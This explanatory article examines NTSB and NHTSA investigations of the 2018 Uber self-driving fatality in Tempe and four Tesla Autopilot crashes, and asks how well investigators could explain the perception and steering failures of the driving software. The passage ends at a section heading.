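# NTSB investigations of the 2018 Uber self-driving fatality and Tesla Autopilot crashes

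## The NTSB and the parts of a driving system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the United States agency that investigates transport accidents. Five of its cases, from crashes between 2016 and 2019, concern cars that software was steering or braking. In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The other four cars were Teslas running Autopilot, which controls speed and steering while the driver watches the road. Two of them drove under trucks crossing the highway, at Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Another hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018, and the last steered out of its lane into a highway divider in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. The Tesla drivers died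 in every crash except the one in Culver City. These cases are of interest now because the findings are detailed and people are asking for explanations of far more complicated software. For Tempe, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists, to a tenth of a second, what label the software gave the pedestrian and which of Uber's rules held back the brakes. It does not explain why the label kept changing. For Mountain View, the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) traces the steering error to the vision software but says that "an exact reason is not known".

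### What the NTSB does

The NTSB was created in 1967. In the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, Congress charged it with investigating accidents, determining their probable cause and recommending changes. It is not part of the Department of Transportation. Its five members are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and they vote on the probable cause and on any changes to the staff's draft, according to NTSB guidance (2024).

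Chief Judge Edwards wrote in a federal court opinion that the NTSB "does not function as a traditional regulatory or adjudicatory body". A different agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has power over car makers and can act against safety defects. The NTSB can only make recommendations, which companies can decline. After the Williston crash, it asked Tesla to limit Autopilot to the conditions Tesla had designed it for. In February 2020, more than two years later, the NTSB changed the status of that request to "Open―Unacceptable Response".

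The NTSB also does not assign blame. Federal regulations define its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", which do not settle anyone's rights or liabilities. A statute also bars anyone from using any part of the Board's final report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, explains that Congress wanted to keep the Board out of such suits, and that the bar also keeps the Board's opinion from unduly influencing them. Board employees may therefore testify to facts they gathered, but they may not give expert opinions.

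The probable cause is the Board's formal statement of why an accident happened. In the Tempe case, it begins with the failure of the woman in the driver's seat to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It then cites Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, and Arizona's poor oversight. It cites no fault in the software, though the report's factual pages describe what the software did.

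The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* on the Tempe crash carried a warning that its contents would be supplemented or corrected. Specialist groups then wrote factual reports, each on one subject. The sixteen-page *Vehicle Automation Report*, written by an NTSB investigator with one group member each from Uber and Volvo, describes the software and the timeline of the crash. The *Operations Factors Factual Report* covers Uber's hiring, training and safety culture. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, companies check such reports for accuracy and may propose findings, but they take no part in the analysis.

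Factual reports go into the public docket, along with interview transcripts, photographs and other evidence. Analysis, findings, probable cause and recommendations appear only in the final report. When the NTSB opened the docket on a midair collision in Dallas, it cautioned readers not to draw conclusions from it about how or why the crash happened. In the Tempe case, the AP (2019) reported on documents that the agency had released on 5 November 2019, two weeks before the Board adopted the final report on 19 November. The bar on using NTSB reports as evidence in court covers the final report, but the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* leaves litigants free to use the factual reports.

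The NTSB tries to finish its investigations within 12 to 24 months, according to the agency's *The Investigative Process*. The Tempe investigation took 20 months and the Mountain View one took 23.

### From sensor to brake

According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), the vast majority of companies working on self-driving cars built their software as a chain of separate programs, each passing its result to the next. A hypothetical case illustrates what each program does. A delivery van is driving itself down an empty street at 10 metres per second (about 22 mph). Forty metres ahead, the wind is blowing a plastic bag towards the van's lane from the left.

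The first part of a driving system is its **sensors**. Cameras record images. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser light, and both measure distance by timing the reflections. Uber's Volvo had eleven cameras, eight radars and one roof-mounted lidar with a range of more than 100 metres. Its software also compared the lidar readings with a detailed map made in advance to work out where the car was.

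**Detection** finds a patch in these readings that seems to be a separate object. **Classification** gives the object a label. Uber's software had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for anything unknown. Suppose the van's software has a label for animals and gives it to the bag.

**Tracking** joins the object's successive positions into a history, because a single position doesn't give its speed or direction. The bag is 6 metres to the left of the van's path when first detected, 5.25 metres from it half a second later, and 4.5 metres from it after one second, so it is moving toward the path at 1.5 metres per second.

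**Path prediction** estimates where an object will go next. Uber's software based this on the object's tracking history and its "goal", the movement the software assumed from the object's label. An object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane would generally get the goal of following that lane. The van's software has labelled the bag an animal and assumes an animal will keep moving as it has been, so it predicts that the bag will be in the van's path in three seconds. The van is now 30 metres from that point and will also reach it in three seconds.

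**Motion planning** compares the two paths and searches for a way to avoid the conflict. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would stop the van in 25 metres, 5 metres short of the conflict, so the planner chooses this. **Control** turns the plan into commands for the brakes, steering and accelerator. The van stops smoothly in an empty street and stays stopped until a plastic bag has gone by.

Engineers had written some of these parts by hand and trained others on examples. Matt Ranney (2018), an engineer on Uber's simulation systems, described the parts of Uber's system in much the same order in his talk *Inside a Self-Driving Uber* on 6 March, twelve days before the Tempe crash. In a version published that June, he also explained how Uber had built each part. Perception, which covers detection, classification and tracking, was "mostly learned models". People had drawn boxes around the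 objects in recordings of San Francisco streets, and Uber had trained its detectors on these labelled recordings. Prediction mixed hand-written algorithms with learned models. The planning software enforced speed limits and traffic laws, and the controls carried out the plan.

That division was common at the time, with developers using learned methods for perception, rules for planning, and a mix of the two for prediction. They could build any component with either learned or classical methods, as *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out, and a typical pairing was a learned object detector followed by a classical route-finding algorithm.

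The two kinds of part also need different repairs. Ranney's slides list "Write New Software" and "Update ML Models" on separate lines, and the talk includes an example of the second. On a narrow street in Pittsburgh, an Uber car came too close to someone getting out of a parked car, and its safety driver had to take over. The software had detected the person but missed the open door. Uber's engineers labelled more data, retrained the model and ran the recording of the same trip through the new version, which left enough room. They fixed the fault without having to find out why the old model had missed the door.

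The results that programs in a driving system pass to one another are as useful to an investigator as the programs themselves. Each result is in a form that people chose, commonly a labeled three-dimensional box, and a car can record every one. According to Ranney, Uber's cars logged all their sensor data and the decisions made from them. But later programs know only what the box contains, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that they cannot recover what earlier programs leave out. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, writes that a fault in such a system is easier to trace to one module, but that a small error in one module can spread through all that follow. In the van, tracking, prediction, planning and control all worked as intended, but the label they relied on was wrong.

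### Who is meant to be driving

Uber and Tesla designed their software for different roles. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Autopilot's two main parts are Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Either one alone is Level 1, but together they make a Level 2 system, or partial driving automation, which requires the driver to watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over. The term "automated driving system" applies only to Levels 3 to 5, where the software performs the entire driving task, at least under some conditions.

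Uber's automated driving system changed lanes, turned and stopped at traffic lights by itself on chosen routes. Because it was still in development, Uber put a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise it and step in during an emergency. The work must have felt much like that of a Tesla driver using Autopilot. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* cites decades of research showing that humans are poor monitors of automation, and uses the term "automation complacency" for the way attention drops when a machine usually gets things right.

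Every such system also has an operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which its makers designed it. Uber's covered city and country roads that it had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. Nobody could switch the software on away from a mapped route, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was suitable. Tesla told its customers that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic, but drivers could turn it on wherever it could detect lane markings. Because Tesla relied on drivers to stay within the stated domain, the NTSB raised the issue in one Autopilot case after another.

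### Where a cause can lie

The account of the van and the bag is a small mechanism-level explanation. It describes the parts of the system, what each one did, and how that led to the outcome. We can use it to work out what would have happened if one part had behaved differently. For example, the van would have driven on if the label had been "other" and a rule had treated unknown objects as stationary.

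The explanation is still incomplete, because a cause can lie in three places. One is **designed logic**, the rules and limits that engineers wrote and can read. The van stopped because someone decided it should stop for animals, perhaps without setting a minimum size. An engineer can find that rule, argue about it, change it and know beforehand what the change will do.

The label came from a **learned component**, whose behaviour is the product of training on data. Training adjusted a large set of numbers until the component labelled most of the examples correctly, but it mislabelled this bag. No line in the program defines a drifting bag as an animal. As Uber did with the car door, the engineers can collect pictures of bags, retrain the component and test whether the new version labels bags correctly. It is harder to determine what in the image produced the label "animal", and the van's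 log, which records the label and the time, does not contain the answer.

The third place to look for causes is **the organisation and its people**. Perhaps the van had stopped for litter forty times that month and nobody had read the logs, or a manager had dropped the tests on windy days to save money. Investigators have long experience of finding such causes through emails, training records and interviews. One event can have causes in all three places, and a thorough account of one may barely cover another. After Tempe, the NTSB made six recommendations to NHTSA, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle administrators and Uber. They concern safety reports, permits and safety management, and do not include changes to the classifier.

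## Williston 2016 and Delray Beach 2019: Teslas that struck crossing trucks

The earliest of the five crashes happened on the clear afternoon of 7 May 2016, on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. A 40-year-old man was driving east in a 2015 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. An oncoming truck turned left across the eastbound lanes, and the Tesla hit the side of its trailer at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, lost its roof, and continued for about 900 feet, hitting a utility pole before it spun to a stop in a front yard. The man died, and the truck driver was unhurt.

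The car stored data on a memory card, which only Tesla had the software to interpret. The company gave investigators 53 kinds of measurement covering the last 42 hours, and the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) uses them to reconstruct the end of the trip. The driver's last recorded action, at 4:34:21 p.m., was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph above the limit. For the final 1 minute 35 seconds, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control detected no vehicle ahead, so it held that speed. Neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved before the collision at 4:36:12.7. The Tesla had forward collision warning (FCW), which alerts the driver to an imminent frontal crash, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes if the driver doesn't. The data suggest that both were switched on, but neither acted, and the log has no record of the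 car identifying the truck.

The Tesla driver had time to see the truck. From the shape of the road, the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other and react. Investigators working for NHTSA, the regulator, returned that December with a rented car and truck and found that the Tesla driver would have had a clear view of the truck for about 7 seconds, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018). The car's log showed a steady 74 mph, so the same investigators rejected a motorist's claim that the Tesla had overtaken her a mile before the crash while she was driving at 85 mph. They could not find out what the Tesla driver had been doing. News reports had mentioned a portable DVD player, but the investigators found only a laptop, probably in a mount by the passenger seat, and it was too badly damaged to work.

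### What the automatic brakes were for

Tesla designed its collision avoidance system, which used a forward camera and a radar, to recognise slow, stopped or slowing vehicles ahead in the same lane. The camera's classifier ran on a chip from a supplier, Mobileye, and relied on a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). Automatic emergency braking acted only if the camera and the radar agreed. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too.

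Neither sensor was well suited to detecting a truck crossing the road. The camera faced the side of a trailer, which NHTSA says would not have been a "true" target in Mobileye's dataset. The radar was meant for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. Radar measures how fast things are approaching, and a truck crossing at a right angle approaches at the car's own speed, just as a bridge or a road sign does. A car that braked for every such echo would also brake for bridges and signs. Engineers on an NHTSA-sponsored project that reported in 2011 had tested automatic braking on crossing vehicles and found that it usually recognised them "very late or not at all prior to impact". They also warned that tuning the system for such crashes could make it brake when it shouldn't.

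NHTSA opened inquiry PE16-007 into the Tesla systems on 28 June 2016 and, as part of it, tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. Both cars avoided a collision in most of the tests where a vehicle ahead had stopped, was moving more slowly or was braking. Neither responded effectively when a realistic dummy vehicle crossed its path or turned left in front of it. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said it had designed automatic emergency braking for crossing traffic in any model up to 2016.

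These tests are good evidence about the system as a whole, because the same car usually stopped for one kind of target and failed to stop for the other. They support the NTSB's finding that the Tesla "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". They didn't test the camera and radar separately, so they can't show which of the two failed to detect the truck at Williston.

### The white trailer and the bright sky

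Before either agency offered an explanation, Tesla wrote in a blog post on 30 June 2016 that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in The Next Web, 2016). It soon added, in a statement in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, that since January 2016 the car had been able to brake for anything that interrupted the ground ahead, if the radar confirmed it. In this case, Tesla thought the trailer's radar signature would have looked much like that of an overhead sign.

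By late July, Tesla sounded less sure. *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016) cites a person familiar with a private briefing, who said Tesla had given Senate staff two theories. Either the cameras and the radar had both missed the trailer, or the cameras had missed it and the computer had dismissed the radar signal as false.

The NTSB's evidence neither confirms nor refutes Tesla's remark about the sky. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness who had been driving behind the truck told investigators that glare was not a problem. But Tesla's remark was about contrast, and a white trailer in full sunlight may be hard for a camera to pick out from a pale sky. The NTSB could not test this because the only images on the memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event. Its findings do not mention the trailer's colour or the sky's brightness.

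Tesla had even less evidence for its statement about what the driver noticed. The log could not show where he was looking, and the NTSB concluded that he was not paying attention to the road at all. Even so, Tesla's remark was soon taken as an explanation of the crash. WRAL TechWire, citing the government and Tesla, reported that the car's "cameras failed to distinguish" the trailer from the sky.

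Tesla's statement also complicates the finding that the system was not designed to identify the truck. That is plainly true of the classifier, but the car could also stop for unclassified objects that both sensors detected, and a trailer across the road might have qualified. The reason it did not stop depends on what the camera and radar registered that afternoon. The log has no entry for the truck, which is consistent with both theories Tesla gave the Senate staff.

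### Torque as a measure of attention

Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The car detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for 25 seconds of that time, or about one per cent.

The car could not monitor the driver visually, so it measured torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. The weight of a resting hand was enough to register. If the car detected no torque for long enough, it displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. A chime followed after 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later. If the driver still did nothing for another 5 seconds, the car began to slow down. Touching the wheel at any point ended the sequence, and the driver could then let go again. In the Williston car, at speeds above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, depending partly on whether there was another vehicle ahead.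 At lower speeds, it appeared only on certain curves.

On his last trip, the driver received the message seven times and the first chime six times. The warnings worked as Tesla had designed them, and he always responded before the louder chime. The longest stretch between alerts without his hands on the wheel was almost six minutes.

The NTSB called steering-wheel torque "a poor surrogate means" of judging engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The measure can also miss an attentive driver, who may watch the road closely with both hands in their lap. Other methods existed by then, such as the infrared camera in the 2018 Cadillac CT6 that tracked the position of the driver's head. The Board recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers find more effective ways to sense whether drivers were engaged.

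The NTSB's probable cause lists the truck driver's failure to yield first, then the Tesla driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". Yet one of its findings is that investigators could not determine the reason for his inattention. Perhaps the Board meant that overreliance explained why he felt able to look away, but that what he was doing instead remained unknown. His pattern of driving that day does suggest overreliance, but the report doesn't explain how the two statements fit together.

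### No defect, but a contributing cause

NHTSA closed its investigation, PE16-007, on 19 January 2017 after finding no defect in the design or performance of automatic emergency braking or Autopilot, and no incident in which they had failed to work as designed. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Eight months later, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance, because it let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against.

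The NTSB and NHTSA agreed about the brakes. The NTSB cited NHTSA's track tests and survey of manufacturers, and it did not say that Tesla should have built a car that stopped for crossing trucks. The agencies differed elsewhere partly because they have different purposes. NHTSA was deciding whether 43,781 cars had a defect that might justify a recall, and it compared them with what other companies were selling. The NTSB investigates only a handful of road crashes a year and looks for broad safety lessons (Insurance Journal, 2017).

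NHTSA and the NTSB both examined Tesla's safeguards against inattentive drivers, and they disagreed about those too. Under US law, misuse that a manufacturer could have foreseen may count as a safety defect, so NHTSA ordered Tesla to disclose which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. NHTSA judged that the resulting safeguards appeared to deal with any unreasonable risk. It credited Tesla with a September 2016 software update that withdrew Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver failed to respond properly to the warnings. The NTSB looked at the system on the Williston car and concluded that it was "not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". The log supports the NTSB's conclusion. The driver responded to every round of warnings and still drove into a truck that had been in view for at least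 7 seconds.

NHTSA's report also said that crashes serious enough to set off an airbag had become almost 40 percent less frequent after Tesla installed Autosteer, a figure that was widely publicized. Quality Control Systems Corp., a consulting firm, sued for the data. It reported in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) that complete mileage figures existed for only 5,714 of the cars. Among those, the rate had risen by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. Neither number is a sound guide to Autopilot's safety, because the firm had doubts about these data too and NHTSA's rates covered all driving, whether Autopilot was on or off. NHTSA did not cite the 40 percent figure when it explained why it was closing the case.

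### Which roads

Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads". Traffic can join or leave a limited-access road only by ramps, so nothing crosses it. US-27A has side roads and driveways, so it is not a limited-access road, but board member Christopher Hart pointed out in a separate statement that it is "arguably a highway" and that very few owners read the manual.

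The car used map data to classify roads. It classed the two-lane road on which the driver began his trip as "non-preferred" because there was no centre divider, and limited him there to 5 mph over the speed limit. It classed US-27A, which has a divider, as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph. The NTSB concluded that a car that could determine its location could also block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and it asked Tesla and the other five manufacturers to add such limits. Restricting Autopilot to Tesla's "preferred" roads would still have allowed its use at Williston, so the restriction would also have had to exclude roads with crossing traffic.

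Tesla responded publicly to the Board's findings by saying it would keep telling customers that "Autopilot is not a fully self-driving technology", according to *NTSB Operational Design Played Role in Tesla Model S Crash*. The other five companies sent the NTSB replies that it classed as acceptable, but Tesla had sent no official reply by January 2020. During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla did argue that limits of this kind "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where the system is suitable. It wrote that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

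The argument is consistent with the SAE levels, but it depends on the driver paying attention, which the Tesla driver at Williston had not done. NHTSA had said in its own report that designers of Level 2 systems should consider restricting their use on unsuitable roads. When the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that manufacturers had such safeguards, NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so.

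### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

The second truck crash happened before dawn, at 6:17 a.m., on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. A 50-year-old man was driving to work in a Tesla Model 3 he had bought about three months earlier. A truck came out of a farm driveway on his right, slowed at the stop sign without stopping, and started across the highway at about 11 mph. The truck driver later said he saw two cars coming and thought one of them had flashed its lights to let him go. The Tesla had not flashed its headlights, which stayed on low beam.

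According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact, at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no torque on the wheel. It gave no warning, and neither he nor the car braked or steered away. The crash killed the driver and tore the roof off the Tesla, which passed under the trailer and coasted for 1,680 feet.

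The NTSB again attributed the driver's inattention to overreliance on automation, but the evidence is weaker for Delray Beach than for Williston. The driver had been using Autopilot for less than ten seconds. The Board counted 7.7 seconds without steering-wheel torque as a sign of disengagement, although it had called torque a poor measure of attention. His wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. The better evidence is that the truck was in plain view on the car's video and he did nothing to avoid it.

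Between the two crashes, Tesla announced substantial changes to Autopilot's hardware in October 2016 and shortened the warning times more than once.

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | One forward camera for Autopilot | Eight, three of them facing forward |
| Images of the crash | None | About 6 seconds of forward video |
| First hands-off warning at the car's speed | After 1 to 5 minutes | After about 25 seconds |
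| Check on the driver | Torque on the wheel | Torque on the wheel |
| Automatic braking | Camera and radar had to agree | Camera and radar had to agree |
| Designed to brake for crossing traffic | No | No |
| Where Autosteer would run | Wherever it detected lane markings | Wherever it detected lane markings |

The quicker warnings made no difference at Delray Beach because the driver's hands were off the wheel for less than 8 seconds. At 69 mph, the first warning was due after roughly 25 seconds. Even a European rule requiring a warning after 15 seconds, which the NTSB had described in its Williston report, would have been too slow. Restricting Autopilot to roads that met Tesla's stated conditions would have made it unavailable to him on that part of US-441, which had 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the crash.

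The Board used sharper wording for Delray Beach than for Williston, where it had criticised the system's design. The contributing causes it listed for Delray Beach included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits.

### What the car saw

The Delray Beach crash happened almost half an hour before sunrise, so the sky was not brightly lit, and the trailer had reflective tape along its side. The Tesla also had newer cameras than the one in Williston, so the two crashes are only loosely comparable. Still, Delray Beach shows that a Tesla could miss a crossing truck without the conditions the company blamed in 2016.

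Tesla told the NTSB that the car's vision software "did not consistently detect and track the truck" and that vision and radar never produced a match. This goes further than anything in the Williston report. It explains why the brakes did not act, since Tesla's engineers had written a rule that required both sensors to agree.

It says much less about the vision system, which is a learned component. "Not consistently" implies that the software detected the truck at some moments but not at others. The NTSB does not report when those moments were, how the software labeled the truck, or what the radar was reporting at the time. It also does not report that engineers ran the recorded video through the software again to see what it detected in each frame. The only evidence of what the vision system detected is Tesla's one-sentence description.

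The truck was outside the system's design, so Tesla had not promised to detect it, but that doesn't explain how the software classified it. A trained classifier can respond to things its makers never prepared it for, and this one apparently did so some of the time. An engineer who wanted the car to detect crossing trucks would need to know why the detection was intermittent. The NTSB could make its main recommendation without knowing this, because keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic would help whichever sensor had missed the truck.

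## Culver City and Mountain View 2018: a fire truck and a highway divider

The two California crashes of early 2018 both happened on divided freeways, where Tesla intended drivers to use Autosteer, and neither involved crossing traffic. Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable types of road would therefore not have prevented them. In each case, the Tesla had been following another vehicle, stopped detecting it, and then accelerated towards a stationary object.

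The acceleration came from a rule that Tesla's engineers had written. The driver sets a cruising speed and a following distance for Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC). While the sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane, TACC keeps that distance behind it. When they no longer detect one, TACC returns to the cruising speed. In effect, TACC treats a lane as clear if the sensors detect no vehicle in it. This is usually reasonable, but these systems have trouble detecting stationary objects, especially just after a vehicle that was hiding them pulls aside. TACC speeds up when the car in front swerves out of the lane, whereas a human driver would probably slow down to find out why.

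### Culver City, 22 January 2018

At 8:40 a.m. a fire truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405, with emergency lights on, because of an earlier crash on the other side of the freeway. A 47-year-old man was driving to work in that lane in a 2014 Tesla Model S, behind a large SUV or pickup. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the Tesla was travelling at 21 mph when the vehicle ahead slowed and then, 3 to 4 seconds before the impact, moved into the lane to its right. With no vehicle left to follow, TACC accelerated towards 80 mph, the cruising speed the driver had set about five minutes earlier, though he remembered setting it to 65. The forward collision warning sounded 0.49 seconds before the impact, when the car was little more than 20 feet from the truck. Automatic emergency braking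 did not activate, and the Tesla hit the truck at 30.9 mph. Nobody was in the truck, and the driver reported no injuries.

If TACC had held its speed after losing the vehicle ahead, the Tesla would have hit the truck at 21 mph, with less than half the energy of the actual crash.

It is harder to explain why the car detected the truck so late. The speed was not the problem, since NHTSA tested automatic braking at up to 45 mph. Tesla's manual warned that TACC might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the car ahead moved out of the way, but it said this applied especially above 50 mph. The NTSB noted that a vehicle that suddenly comes into view leaves the system little time to assess it, and that Tesla's automatic braking required the camera and radar to agree. Tesla added that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. Any of these factors may have applied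 to the fire truck, which was parked at an angle, but investigators could not tell which did because the camera's data were not available.

Other carmakers' systems had the same difficulty. In 2018 Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, tested ten models, including a Tesla Model S, and several performed inadequately when they encountered a stationary vehicle.

The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and that he never saw the fire truck. Another motorist thought he was looking down at a phone or some other device. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that. It did not detect them in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, but it gave no warning because Tesla's software allowed ten minutes of hands-off driving below 25 mph.

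The Board blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, as it had at Williston. But this time it included Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving, in the probable cause instead of listing it as a contributing factor. Tesla told Consumer Reports (2019) that it had since adjusted the timing of its warnings and that, according to its own data, drivers were safer with Autopilot than without it.

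### Mountain View, 23 March 2018

Two months later, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving a 2017 Tesla Model X south on US Highway 101 to his job at Apple. He was in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane. The leftmost lane was an exit to State Route 85. A gore, a paved wedge not meant for traffic, separated the two lanes where they diverged. It was 630 feet long, with a white line down each side and no markings in between. A concrete barrier stood at its wide end, behind a crash attenuator, a long metal cushion that collapses to slow a car.

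Autopilot had been on without a break for almost 19 minutes. The driver had set TACC to 75 mph, in a 65 mph zone, and to the shortest following distance. The NTSB took these readings from the car's log, which recorded them about once a second:

| Seconds before impact | Distance to attenuator | Speed | Distance to car ahead | Steering wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 654 feet | 64.2 mph | 84 feet | 1.6° left |
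| 5.9 | 560 feet | 64.1 mph | 82 feet | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 | 466 feet | 63.1 mph | 80 feet | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 375 feet | 61.9 mph | None detected | 0.3° right |
| 2.9 | 284 feet | 62.4 mph | None detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 | 190 feet | 65.3 mph | None detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 | 92 feet | 68.4 mph | None detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 | 0 | 70.8 mph | Not recorded | Not recorded |

At 5.9 seconds before the crash, just past the tip of the gore, Autosteer turned the wheel slightly to the left. Within a second the wheel was almost straight again, and by 3.9 seconds the car was about centred between the two lines of the gore. Dashcam footage from a northbound car shows that the sedan the Tesla had been following was still in the carpool lane, so this time the Tesla had moved away. As in Culver City, TACC no longer had a vehicle in front and accelerated, this time from 61.9 mph towards 75.

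The car gave no warning and did not brake. It detected no hands on the wheel from the moment it steered left. The driver was approaching two traffic cones, a plastic barricade lying on its side and then the attenuator in clear weather, but he neither braked nor steered. The impact tore off the front of the Tesla, two other cars ran into it, and its battery caught fire. Witnesses pulled the driver out before the flames reached him. He died in hospital that afternoon.

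The NTSB explained that the car did not brake because Tesla had built its collision warning and automatic braking to recognise vehicles, not roadside equipment. NHTSA did not require these systems to detect anything other than vehicles, and its tests used only vehicles as targets. That limitation did not explain the steering, because Autosteer was meant to keep the car in its lane.

### Why the car steered left

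Autosteer uses a camera and software to detect the lane markings and predict where the lane will go, and the steering follows that prediction. The investigators therefore examined several things that might have caused a wrong prediction.

One was the condition of the line separating the gore from the Tesla's lane, which had worn away and faded along the first half of the gore, where the car steered left. NTSB investigators drove the same stretch four days later, at about the same time of day, and their video shows the gore's left-hand line more clearly than this right-hand one. Tesla's instructions told drivers not to use Autosteer where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous", but a driver on a six-lane freeway could hardly be expected to switch it off for a few hundred feet of faded markings.

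Another was the sun, which was 6 degrees to the left of the camera's line of sight and about 26 degrees above the horizon. Tesla's manual lists bright light among the things that can impair Autosteer. The investigators found that the glare caused a human no more than discomfort and that the lines were easy to see. This is good evidence about the driver's view but little evidence about the camera's, and the NTSB accepted that it could not determine the glare's effect on the vision system with certainty.

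The gore also lacked the diagonal stripes that some highway authorities paint inside such areas, and California added them that July. The NTSB asked Tesla whether the stripes would have kept the car out. Tesla answered that they would not have affected the software in that car, though they might help later versions. The Board then found that the missing stripes had probably not contributed to the crash. It reported no test of its own, so the finding seems to rest on Tesla's answer.

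After the NTSB removed Tesla as a formal party to the investigation, the company's engineers suggested in correspondence with the agency that the system had probably lost its prediction of the lane lines for a moment "and/or identified a stronger lane line on the left side of the gore".

The "and/or" joins two different errors. The software may have lost its prediction and briefly had no lane to follow, or it may have picked up the stronger line and followed the wrong lane. In the second case, it would have mistaken the far edge of the gore for the left edge of the Tesla's lane, and as that edge veered away, Autosteer would have steered left to stay in the middle of the supposed lane. The worn paint fits this second explanation well. So does the car's nearly straight path for about three seconds afterwards, centred between two white lines, where Autosteer normally puts a car. But these are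 only hints, and both errors could have happened in turn.

The NTSB explained no more than the engineers had. It wrote that "an exact reason is not known" and that the movement was "associated with" software that failed to predict the lane's path accurately. Later, in a passage about warnings, it wrote that the system had "momentarily lost lane line prediction", which treats half of Tesla's guess as fact. The formal finding attributes the steering to limitations in the vision software's ability to keep to the appropriate lane. This identifies the component at fault but otherwise only repeats that the car left its lane.

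Other evidence suggests that the weakness was general. In 2018 the American Automobile Association tested four cars with Level 2 systems, including a Tesla with Autopilot. The systems did best on open freeways and struggled in moderate traffic and where lanes split or merged. Most could not stay in their lane on curved sections. These results make the Mountain View error less surprising but don't explain why it happened.

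### The same swerve on other mornings

The driver's family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered his car towards this gore many times before the crash. On 19 March, four days before his death, the driver texted the friend in Chinese that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again" that morning, at the place where Route 85 splits off.

The NTSB checked the hour of his morning commute in 15 days of the car's logs and found two incidents that matched. On 27 February and 19 March, Autosteer turned the car left, and he steered back to the right within two seconds. His hands were on the wheel both times. The log had no GPS positions, so the investigators worked out from his daily routine that the car had been near the gore, which the text message makes close to certain for 19 March.

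Repeated swerves in one place suggest that something lasting about the place, such as its geometry or paint, regularly misled the software, whereas a single swerve might have been caused by unusual light that morning. The fault also seems to have persisted across software versions, since the February swerve happened before Tesla's service centre installed a new version on 12 March.

Because the error recurred, engineers could also have tested it by driving a similar car with the same software past the gore at different hours, or with the faded line repainted, and recording which lane the software predicted each time. If the crashed car still had camera images from any of those mornings, they could have rerun the software on them. The NTSB describes no such test. It did drive past the gore, but to judge the paint and the glare.

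### Later software

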